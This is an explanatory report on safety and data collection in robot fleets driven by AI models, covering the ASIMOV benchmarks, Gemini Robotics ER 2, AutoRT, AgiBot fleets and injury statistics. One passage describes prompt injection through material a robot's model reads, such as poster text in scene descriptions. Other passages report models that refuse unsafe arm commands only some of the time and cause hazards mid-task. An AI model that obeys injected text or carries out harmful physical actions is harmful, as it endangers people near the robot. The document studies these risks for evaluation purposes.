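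The score measures judgement about situations, and most of the benchmark doesn't require a robot to move. Sermanet and colleagues did show a robot rejecting actions that broke its constitution, but a robot can still spill a cup of coffee after correctly agreeing to carry it.

### Can a model notice danger in time?

A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests judgments closer to those a working robot has to make. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues describe it in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They argue that waiting for reports of accidents caused by robots would allow a great deal of suffering and still produce little data.

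In the first of the benchmark's three parts, a model judges the risk and severity of injuries. In the second, it receives safety instructions for a particular robot body, then sees an image and must point to the items it may handle. The equivalent for AutoRT would be to ask which objects on the table weigh less than a book, which the model would have to judge from what it sees rather than from a written list.

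The third part uses video. For one question, the model must identify the last moment when someone could have prevented an injury. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives an example in which a child is near an electrical outlet. The model identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds into the video.

AutoRT left out the part of Asimov's First Law that forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction. A duty to prevent harm is useful only if the robot can see harm coming and knows how long it has to act. ASIMOV-2.0 tests that ability, but a robot that knows when to intervene may still not know how to do so safely.

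*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, reports that the results showed three weaknesses. The models understood danger better in text than in video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body, and smaller models that can run on the robot scored lower than large ones in data centres.

The last of these forces a trade-off, because a robot that must react quickly benefits from an on-board model, which is likely to have worse judgement. The first weakness partly favours AutoRT's design, because its language model judged tasks from text.

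Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason through a robot's physical limits before answering, whereas AutoRT only put such limits in a prompt.

### Google's robot-safety evaluations in 2026

Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. One of them, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans a task and hands each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into motor commands. AutoRT similarly divides the work between a language model and its collect policies. But ER 2 also monitors a continuous video feed while the robot works, so it can stop a task that starts to go wrong.

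*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts correctly whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. AutoRT's affordance filter had to make roughly the same decisions. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the new benchmark also tests whether the model keeps monitoring the robot's surroundings and enforcing safety limits while the robot works.

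Google reports that ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and at detecting people nearby. In one demonstration, ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person came close and let it resume only when the area was clear, a kind of intervention that AutoRT's language model could not make.

The developer made these comparisons itself, and doing better than another model does not show how often a robot will hurt someone. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, warns that the model's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers reserve the term "safety-rated" for functions that meet a recognised standard of reliability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also tells users not to rely on the newer model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport.

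A force limit or a simple distance sensor still seems worth having, partly because ER 2 can misjudge when events happen. In a test of finding key events in video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking at normal speed covers more than a metre in that time, though the test did not measure how fast the robot stops for people.

Google DeepMind compares its approach to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, each with holes, that together stop most hazards. The slices are semantic, physical and operational safety, which correspond to AutoRT's constitution, force limits and human supervisors. Stacking them helps only if the holes are in different places. A force sensor and a language model fail for different reasons, but AutoRT's task prompt and filter probably made many of the same mistakes.

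The operational part also depends on where the robot works. *ARC* argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but not sufficient, because a model's test results do not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind leaves much of this to its users, who are responsible for using the models and their equipment safely.

### When models control the arms

Two projects outside Google have tested models that direct robots. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models on four unsafe instructions involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol were not among the four. Refusing most of the time is weak protection because a person can ask again, and four instructions cover very few of the hazards in a home or office.

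The models' skill is also improving quickly. On a separate set of tasks, Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is better at moving objects may have fewer accidents when it follows good instructions, but it can do more damage when it follows a bad one. The researchers also kept a simpler safeguard, software that cut any command back to the arms' operating limits.

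The other project deals more directly with the difference between a safe task and safe execution. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. Some tasks call for a refusal, others call for repairing a plan that would cause harm, and a third group involves hazards that appear only while the robot is working.

In one example, Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. In another, Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water. A filter like AutoRT's could easily have approved "move the cup", because the danger was in the route the cup took. RoboRisk also tests injection, in which instructions reach a model through material it was only supposed to read. AutoRT might have been vulnerable to this, because its scene descriptions went straight into the language model's prompt, and a description could include the words on a poster.

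The researchers then added a safety system with three checkpoints that use the same safety policy as the planning model. It reduced harm with all six models they tested, and the physical robot caused no harm with four of them. This is a good result, but the test was small. If each of the 13 physical tasks ran once, a model that causes harm one time in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of causing none.

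## What AutoRT's data was worth, and how later fleets gather theirs

AutoRT's robots recorded about 77,000 episodes in seven months. Ahn and colleagues report how many episodes each collect policy produced and how often each policy succeeded. The shares, numbers of successes and totals in this table are calculated from their figures.

| Collect policy | Episodes | Share of episodes | Success rate | Successes |
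|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted policy | 73,293 | 94.8% | 21% | about 15,400 |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 4.0% | 82% | about 2,500 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 1.2% | 4.7% | about 44 |
| Total | 77,289 | 100% | 23% | about 17,900 |

AutoRT collected 96% of its episodes without anyone steering the robots, but almost all of those episodes came from the scripted policy, which could only pick things up. The language model could suggest folding a cloth or stacking boxes, but in 19 episodes out of 20 it only helped to choose what to pick up.

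The script's 21% success rate is close to those of the scripts that the earlier projects started with. Those projects switched to a learned policy once it did better than the script, but AutoRT never reached that point. RT-2 had a success rate of 4.7%, which was too low for it to become the fleet's main source of data. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because RT-2 attempted a wider range of tasks, such as opening drawers.

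In their conclusion, Ahn and colleagues call AutoRT's 77,000 episodes "real-world demonstrations". AutoRT's operators recorded only about 2,500 successful demonstrations in the usual sense of the word.

The operators' 4% share is surprisingly small, since there were enough supervisors for a share of between about a fifth and a third. Ahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. Demonstrations probably took longer than scripted picks, so the operators' share of the recorded hours must have been larger than 4%, but the paper doesn't give a total.

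The fleet also collected data slowly, averaging about 370 episodes a day, counting weekends, while MT-Opt's seven fixed arms could record about 23,000. AutoRT was built to gather data from new scenes, so its robots had to drive to one for most attempts. To make up for the slower pace, each episode has to be more useful than one recorded at a bin.

### Measuring variety

Ahn and colleagues measured success mainly by the diversity of the data because they doubted that existing training methods could make full use of it. They thought reinforcement learning was hard to scale to so many different settings and imitation learning needed nearly perfect examples.

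To measure the diversity of the instructions, they converted each one into an embedding of 512 numbers, scaled to have length 1, and calculated the average distance between instructions. For two embeddings a and b, the distance d follows from their dot product:

d² = 2 − 2(a · b)

The distance between two identical instructions is 0, and between two unrelated ones, with a dot product of zero, it is √2, or about 1.414. The average distance across a large collection cannot be much higher than this, so the paper lists 1.414 as the optimum.

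On this measure of variety, the instructions used for RT-1 averaged 1.073 and those for BC-Z averaged 1.070. AutoRT's averaged 1.100 when a vision-language model called PaLI described the scenes, and 1.137 when another called FlexCap did. AutoRT's instructions were more varied, but they closed only 8% of the gap between RT-1's average and the optimum with PaLI, and 19% with FlexCap.

These scores are also weak evidence of what the robots did. Ahn and colleagues compared the two vision-language models on tasks proposed for 70 sampled scenes, without having robots carry out the tasks. FlexCap mentioned colours more often, which may account for some of its lead. The scripted policy would make nearly the same motion for "pick up the yellow box" and "pick up the stapler", even though the wording differs.

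The researchers measured visual diversity with AutoRT's novelty score, which is based on how far an episode lies from clusters of earlier data. They compared up to 1,000 successful episodes from each collect policy with episodes from RT-1's dataset. Episodes from all three AutoRT policies scored higher than RT-1's, and those from AutoRT's human operators scored highest. Human operators also collected every RT-1 episode, so AutoRT's higher scores probably came from working in more varied places rather than from better control of the arm.

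The size of that advantage depends on which episodes formed the clusters, which the paper doesn't specify. If many came from RT-1's dataset, RT-1's episodes would lie close to the clusters and score low.

Neither measure captures how the arm moved. When Ahn and colleagues plotted the gripper's paths, the operators' paths varied much more than the script's. The researchers expected a shortage of varied, useful motion to become the next bottleneck in robot learning, because models can already learn about objects and words from the internet. By that standard, the 4% of episodes from operators may have been worth more than the 95% from the script.

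Variety can also make data harder to learn from. AutoRT's dataset contains over 6,650 different instructions, each with an average of about 12 episodes, of which fewer than three succeeded, so there may be little for a policy to imitate. BC-Z had about 260 episodes per task, but its policy still failed more often than it succeeded on the training tasks that the researchers tested.

### A training test with 34 attempts

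Ahn and colleagues made one direct test of whether AutoRT's data could improve a policy. They fine-tuned an RT-1 model on an equal mixture of its original data and AutoRT's. They describe the method as filtered behaviour cloning, which means imitating only the episodes that succeeded. They therefore presumably left out the roughly 59,000 failures, which QT-Opt would have learned from.

The researchers chose two kinds of task that RT-1 did badly. One was picking up objects from three heights (a desk, a shorter table and the floor), with four tasks at each. The other was wiping a table, with five differently worded instructions. The robot tried every task twice.

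| Training data | Picking from different heights | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1's original data | 0 of 24 | 1 of 10 |
| Original data and all AutoRT data | 3 of 24 | 3 of 10 |
| Original data and AutoRT's human demonstrations | 0 of 24 | 2 of 10 |

These numbers are too small to establish much. If the AutoRT data made no difference and the three successful picks fell at random among the 48 attempts by the first two models, all three would come from the retrained model about 12% of the time. For wiping, a result at least as favourable would occur by chance about 29% of the time. Two attempts at the same task are also not fully independent, which weakens the evidence further.

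Ahn and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the autonomous data was useful, since the model could no longer pick from different heights without it. This is plausible because the scripted policy only picked things up, on whatever surfaces the robots found, while the prompt for human operators ruled out simple picking. But the evidence is again three successes against none, and even the better model failed 21 times out of 24.

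The researchers call the gains modest and describe the test as a sanity check. Among other limitations, they say AutoRT relies on autonomous policies that may only manage simple tasks or may fail in unfamiliar places, which leaves fewer successful episodes. They also say that having few examples of each task makes learning harder.

Ahn and colleagues criticized AutoRT's design for treating data collection and policy training as separate jobs, which meant the robots did not get better at collecting data over the months. They expected the best results from developing the two together, as QT-Opt and the waste-sorting project had done.

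### Sixteen robots making tea and stocking shelves

Two recent projects involving the Chinese robot maker AgiBot did connect collection and training. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots to improve a single policy for eight tasks. Four involved restocking shop shelves and refrigerators. The other four were making tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, and each usually took three to five minutes.

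The robots practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. They uploaded every episode to a central learner, which sent back updated policies as they worked. When a robot needed help, an operator could take over and correct it, as in BC-Z. Unlike BC-Z, the system also used reinforcement learning to learn from failures.

The method resembles QT-Opt but computes the training target differently. QT-Opt's search for the best action in the next state could pick one whose value the network had overestimated. Wang and colleagues trained another network to predict the range of values that the Q-function gives to actions the robots actually took in such a state. The target uses a high value from this range, such as the one that only the best tenth of the actions exceed.

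The software becomes more cautious when the prediction is uncertain. During live practice, it chose the point in the range, τ, with this formula, subject to upper and lower limits:

τ = 0.9 − 0.3 × H

H ranges from 0, when the network confidently predicts a single value, to 1, when it assigns every value the same probability. When H is 0.5, for example, τ is 0.75, and the target uses the value that a quarter of the actions exceed.

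The policy's average score rose from 0.76 after training on human demonstrations to 0.88 after reinforcement learning on stored data, and then to 0.95 after the four hours of practice. More than half of the improvement came before the live practice. A policy trained by imitation, with about 60 robot-hours of its own practice and human corrections, reached 0.85.

Evaluators scored each step of the four long tasks separately and gave half marks for a step with a minor flaw or one retry. A robot that completed five of six steps and failed the last would score 0.83, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that the robots completed 95% of the tasks. The average on the long tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.91 during live practice.

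The 60 hours of practice also came after many more hours of human work. People supplied about 80% of the 652.5 hours of stored data, through 336.6 hours of demonstrations and 187.9 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. The rest came from earlier policies.

### Ninety-six robots and a lunch break

The second project tried to remove human corrections from the practice stage. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, trained a separate policy for each of five tabletop tasks. The hardest was packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which took two to three minutes. The largest fleet had 96 robots.

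Each policy first imitated human demonstrations. Operators then watched the robots and took over to correct mistakes. Finally, the robots practised without corrections while operators marked each episode as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

In the last stage, the policy imitated only the robots' successful episodes, and the failures determined which parts it studied most. Suppose a robot drops the charger while passing it from one gripper to the other. The software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the failure. It then searches the whole fleet's successful episodes for stretches in which the camera views and arm positions looked similar, and typically keeps the ten closest matches. It adds a second before and after each match, and the policy trains on those segments more often. (The dropped charger is an invented case.)

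With this selection and 16 robots, the policy for packing phones improved from 79.2% success to 86.7%. When Yu and colleagues turned off the search and trained on all successful episodes equally, success fell to 64.2%. More practice data can evidently make a policy worse than it was at the start, even when every episode in the data is a success.

Larger fleets generally produced better policies. With 96 robots, phone packing reached 98.3%, but with eight robots it ended up worse than before practice. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may not record enough varied successes to match the failures. Each robot practised for the same length of time, and larger fleets therefore recorded more data, so the experiment can't show whether 96 robots are better than 16 robots running six times as long.

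The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not been used in training. These results are much more convincing than those from AutoRT's 34 attempts, although both test robots were the same model as the others and did the same fixed tasks.

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 on one day and produced 9,834 episodes in about 660 robot-hours. AutoRT's fleet would have needed almost four weeks to record as many. But the 96 robots needed people to label episodes and reset scenes, so they stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch. They completed about 24 episodes a minute, so the operators together had to judge an episode and prepare a scene every two and a half seconds on average.

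Outside the lunch break, only about 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out a task at any moment. Faults accounted for 1.3% of the fleet's time, so much of the remaining idle time was presumably spent waiting for resets. QT-Opt's arms, by contrast, didn't need a person to label or reset each grasp and could run overnight.

### Who does what in each fleet

| | AutoRT | 16-robot AgiBot fleet | 96-robot AgiBot fleet |
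|---|---|---|---|
| Period of collection | seven months | four hours | one working day |
| Who chooses the task | a language model | researchers | researchers |
| Who acts | mostly a script, sometimes a person or RT-2 | the policy in training, with human corrections | the policy in training |
| Who labels success | not stated | not stated | operators |
| Who resets the scene | usually nobody, as the robot drives on | not stated | operators |
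| Change in performance | 0 to 3 successes in 24 picks | average score from 0.88 to 0.95 | phone packing from 79.2% to 98.3% |

Neither AgiBot fleet used AutoRT's central idea, a language model that generates tasks for robots as they move through a building. Both were used to make a policy reliable at known tasks, which takes many attempts at each one. In a day, the 96 robots made nearly 10,000 attempts at packing a phone, while AutoRT averaged about 12 attempts per instruction over seven months.

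Labelling remains difficult to automate, but some jobs come with records that software can use to label the data. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes Scanford, a robot system that photographs library shelves and uses a vision-language model to identify the books. The system then uses the library's catalogue to label the images without human help. The robot saved 18.7 hours of manual scanning, and training on its images made the model better at identifying books on the shelves and reading text in several languages.

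Scanford comes closer than the AgiBot fleets to Everyday Robots' hope that useful work would also produce useful data. But its data teaches a model to read rather than teaching a robot to handle objects. Scanford can check its readings against the library's catalogue, while a robot folding shirts has no similar record for checking how well it did. Scanning a shelf also avoids most of the reset problem.

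### The case for demonstrations

Google later trained *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a vision-language-action model, on thousands of hours of expert demonstrations, which operators recorded over 12 months by controlling a fleet of two-armed ALOHA 2 robots. The training data also included web documents, computer code, images, audio and video.

Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, told Meares (2025), in *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, that the team trained the model on a huge number of tasks instead of perfecting one at a time. She recalls asking a robot to "slam dunk" a toy basketball, an object it had never encountered, and it succeeded on the first try. One anecdote from the project's leader is weak evidence of how reliably the model handles new tasks, and some of its understanding of basketball must have come from the web data. Still, practising only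 grasping would not have taught the robot to put a ball through a hoop.

The AgiBot results also support using human demonstrations, although both papers argue for learning from the fleet's own experience. In the project by Yu and colleagues, average success across the five tasks was 36.3% after the first demonstrations and 81.0% after human corrections. Practice without corrections then raised it to 97.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from human corrections, before the robots began practising alone.

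A policy that rarely succeeds would have had few good episodes to imitate in that last stage. AutoRT's RT-2 was in roughly this position, with 44 successes spread over many tasks and buildings.

### The case for practice

Yu and colleagues also provide the best evidence for practice. Practice reduced the average failure rate from 19% to 2.7%, a large difference if a robot is to be left working. Further human corrections might not have achieved this, because as the fleets grew during the correction stage, the benefit levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third, possibly because the operators could not watch so many robots closely.

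The practised policies even did better than people controlling the same kind of robot, succeeding 97.3% of the time compared with about 81%. Each of the six operators made 20 attempts at every task. It would be hard for a policy that only copies demonstrations to do better than the people who recorded them. However, the scoring was strict. In three of the tasks, for example, a pause of more than eight seconds counted as a failure, so some operators may have failed attempts that they would have completed with more time.

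Practice is most clearly worthwhile when a company needs a robot to do one job, such as packing phones, thousands of times. It is harder to justify for a household robot that needs hundreds of skills. If each skill took a run like the one for packing phones, 100 skills would occupy 96 robots for 100 working days, and people would have to label and reset nearly a million episodes. Training one policy on several tasks, as Wang and colleagues did, may reduce the robot time and labour, but they tested only eight tasks.

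## Accidents, damage and near misses in the public record

The teams behind Google's robot fleets do not describe any injuries caused by the robots during data collection, but they also do not state that none occurred. Their papers are about how well the robots learned, and the researchers mostly mention damage when it affected the results. Levine and colleagues, for example, describe worn gripper fingers because the wear changed how the arms grasped.

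In this table, "not mentioned" means that the team left the subject out of its account, which is not evidence that nothing happened.

| Project | Damage, collisions and faults | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 grasping arms | Gripper fingers wore down unevenly | Not mentioned |
| QT-Opt | Not mentioned for the seven arms; four fingers came off in a later test on a different robot | Not mentioned |
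| MT-Opt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Everyday Robots | Collisions in door tests counted as failures, with no separate total; sensors detected holes in a solid floor | Not mentioned |
| Waste-sorting study | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AutoRT | Operators refused 14 unsuitable tasks in a sample of 259 | Company describes the operation as safe, without a count |

### Broken fingers, dark rooms and sore backs

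Broken gripper fingers are the only damage in the table that anyone counted. Bodnar and colleagues broke four in 210 attempts with QT-Opt, or about one every 52 attempts. The original arms cannot have broken fingers that often, because they would have lost about 11,000 over 580,000 grasps. The rate therefore applies only to one gripper in one test, and there is no comparable count for the arm farms.

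The door-opening tests counted hitting something with anything but the gripper as a failure. The policy failed about 67 of its 560 attempts, so at most about one attempt in eight involved such a collision. The real proportion was probably much lower, since a robot could also fail by not getting the door open. This maximum doesn't cover the 12,000 demonstrations or the robots' ordinary work in the offices.

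Two of the reported faults could have been dangerous in other circumstances. In one, the robots kept grasping after the laboratory's lights switched off at night. The limits on where a gripper could go don't depend on the camera, so they should still have kept it over the bin. A robot moving around an office in the dark would have been more of a concern.

In the other fault, skylights made Everyday Robots machines falsely detect holes in the floor, so they would not move. This was inconvenient but safe, whereas failing to detect a real staircase would be dangerous.

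Near misses on the QT-Opt arms would have been easy to overlook. Kalashnikov and colleagues thank two people for overseeing the robots but left the arms unattended at night and at weekends. An arm couldn't hurt anyone in an empty room, but only sensor logs or damaged equipment would have revealed that it had hit the side of the bin.

The clearest physical harm to people in these papers is the back pain that Ibarz and colleagues report from resetting scenes by hand in two experiments, neither part of an arm farm. This and the joint pain among Chinese teleoperators suggest that repetitive work may harm people in robot-data projects more often than collisions do. Three examples are too few to establish this, and people may be more willing to report back pain than a collision with a robot.

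Former staff could fill some of the gaps. Axios's summary of Brøndmo's essay mentions that the robots improvised dances in the evenings but doesn't mention any accidents, though a short article about the pace of robotics might well leave out a minor one.

### What "safely" meant for AutoRT

Google DeepMind comes closest to claiming a clean record. In its announcement of AutoRT, it writes that the system "safely orchestrated as many as 20 robots simultaneously" over seven months, but it does not define "safely" or give a count of incidents.

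The company's statement most naturally means that no robot hurt anyone, but it could also mean that nothing serious happened, or that the safeguards worked whenever something went wrong. The last could be true even of a fleet that few people would call safe, such as one where an arm bumped into someone every week and the force limit stopped it each time.

In the AutoRT paper, Ahn and colleagues measured whether proposed tasks were safe, not whether the robots moved safely. A task had to be both safe and feasible to count as acceptable, so a proposal to lift a table lowered the score even if the arm would probably just fail to lift it. A proposal to pick up a sponge counted as acceptable even if the arm might have knocked over a mug on the way.

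The researchers checked AutoRT's safety themselves, and Google DeepMind does not name anyone outside the company who verified that it operated safely. To judge that claim, an outsider would most need to know how many hours the robots spent near people, how often they touched someone, and how often the force limit or an emergency button stopped them. The force limit worked automatically, so software could have recorded each stop, but Ahn and colleagues describe the limit without reporting how often it was triggered.

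The list of familiar names that AutoRT used to choose destinations included "human" and "socket", although its rules excluded tasks with people or electrical objects. This suggests that hazards can enter a system through parts that nobody designed with safety in mind, though these two names probably had little effect on where the robots went, since the software averaged all the names together.

The paper is more cautious than the announcement. Ahn and colleagues accept that AutoRT needs some human supervision, and they expect methods for verifying safety to become more complex and important as robots improve.

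### How much a clean record could prove

The calculation below assumes that the waste-sorting robots injured nobody during the 9,527 hours of experience used to train them. Herzog and colleagues do not claim this, so the result shows only what could be concluded from such a record.

If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

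e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/T

For 9,527 hours, the bound is 3/9,527, or about one injury every 3,200 robot-hours. US injury statistics use a base of 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. On that base, the bound is about 63 injuries.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rate for private employers at 2.4 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours in 2023, and it has been between two and three for years. The upper bound on the robots' rate is about 26 times as high. The robots were not necessarily that dangerous, but 9,527 hours without a reported injury are too few to rule it out.

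The next table shows how likely a clean record would be at different true injury rates.

| True rate per 200,000 robot-hours | Expected injuries in 9,527 hours | Chance of no injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 24 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 63 | 3.0 | 5% |

Even a fleet with ten times the ordinary injury rate would record no injuries about a third of the time. To bring the upper bound down to 2.4, the robots would have to run for about 250,000 hours without an injury. Twenty robots working eight hours every weekday would take about six years to do that.

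The comparison with workplace statistics is rough because robot-hours and worker-hours measure different kinds of exposure. An hour of work exposes one person to all the hazards of a job, including falls and heavy lifting, and the rate of 2.4 covers them all. An hour of robot operation may expose nobody or everyone in a café, but only to the hazards of the robot. If one person supervised five robots, 9,527 robot-hours would be about 1,900 hours of that person's work, and the upper bound would be 315 per 200,000 supervisor-hours.

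Most of the waste-sorting practice also took place in the laboratory, not the offices. If episodes lasted equally long in both, the offices accounted for only about 540 of the 9,527 hours. Even if no one was injured in those hours, the upper bound on the injury rate would be about 1,100 per 200,000 hours, which is too high to be reassuring. The total probably leaves out the time robots spent driving between waste stations, when they were likely to meet people in corridors.

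AutoRT's developers don't report its total operating hours, but the same reasoning applies to the whole period. If "safely" means that nobody was hurt in seven months, the true rate could still have been as high as three injuries every seven months.

### What US employers had to report

A minor accident could easily have left no public record, because US law requires employers to report only severe injuries promptly. Since 2015, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required employers to report a work-related death within eight hours, and an injury that leads to in-patient hospitalization, amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. California, where Everyday Robots was based, has its own safety agency with similar rules.

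Many employers must also keep a log of less serious injuries, such as those that need more than first aid or keep someone off work. OSHA does not routinely require this log in some industries it considers low-hazard, including software publishing and scientific research. How an employer classifies a robotics laboratory can therefore affect whether it has to keep one.

Under these rules, an operator who put a plaster on a pinched finger would not appear in any official record. A cut that needed stitches, or a sore back that led to medical treatment or time off work, would go in the log if the employer had to keep one. The employer would not have to tell OSHA if a robot broke its gripper, dented a door or stopped just short of someone's face. The log covers employees, not visitors.

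An accident at Everyday Robots could be missing from OSHA's public database of severe injuries, even if it put someone in hospital. The database covers workplaces under federal OSHA, while California's own agency handles most private employers in the state.

### What robot safety standards require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers how a company installs and uses it. A US standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots, including arms on wheeled bases. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, so these standards are largely voluntary, but an inspector can use them as evidence of what a careful employer should have done.

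The standards start with a risk assessment, in which a company works out when people might come close to the robot, how badly it could hurt them and how likely that is. The company should then reduce the risk through design where possible, before relying on barriers, warnings or training. The robot needs an emergency stop, and its safety functions must meet a required level of reliability. If people share its workspace, it must stop or slow down before reaching them, or limit its force so that contact doesn't injure them.

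AutoRT had some of the same kinds of protection, including emergency buttons and a limit on joint force. But describing these features does not show that a robot meets a standard. An assessor would want to know what force triggers a stop, how much harder the arm might press before it halts, and how reliably the sensor works. The paper does not include this information, though the AutoRT team may have established it internally.

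Industrial standards also do not quite fit a research robot in an office. Factory workers can receive training before they enter a robot's area, while someone getting coffee may not know that the robot is collecting data. A company can follow these standards without publishing its risk assessment or a list of near misses.

### Newer fleets

The public record on the newer AgiBot fleets has much the same gap. Yu and colleagues report that faults took up 1.3% of their 96-robot fleet's time, or roughly nine robot-hours a day. This is a useful measure of reliability, but it does not separate a jammed gripper from an arm that hit someone.

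That fleet also shows why robot-hours can be a poor measure of risk. Its operators reset the scene by hand between episodes, so people reached into the robots' workspaces nearly 10,000 times in a day. The danger may have been small if the arms reliably stayed still during resets, but otherwise every reset could have caused an injury. A single day without injuries would still be compatible with a true rate of up to three a day.
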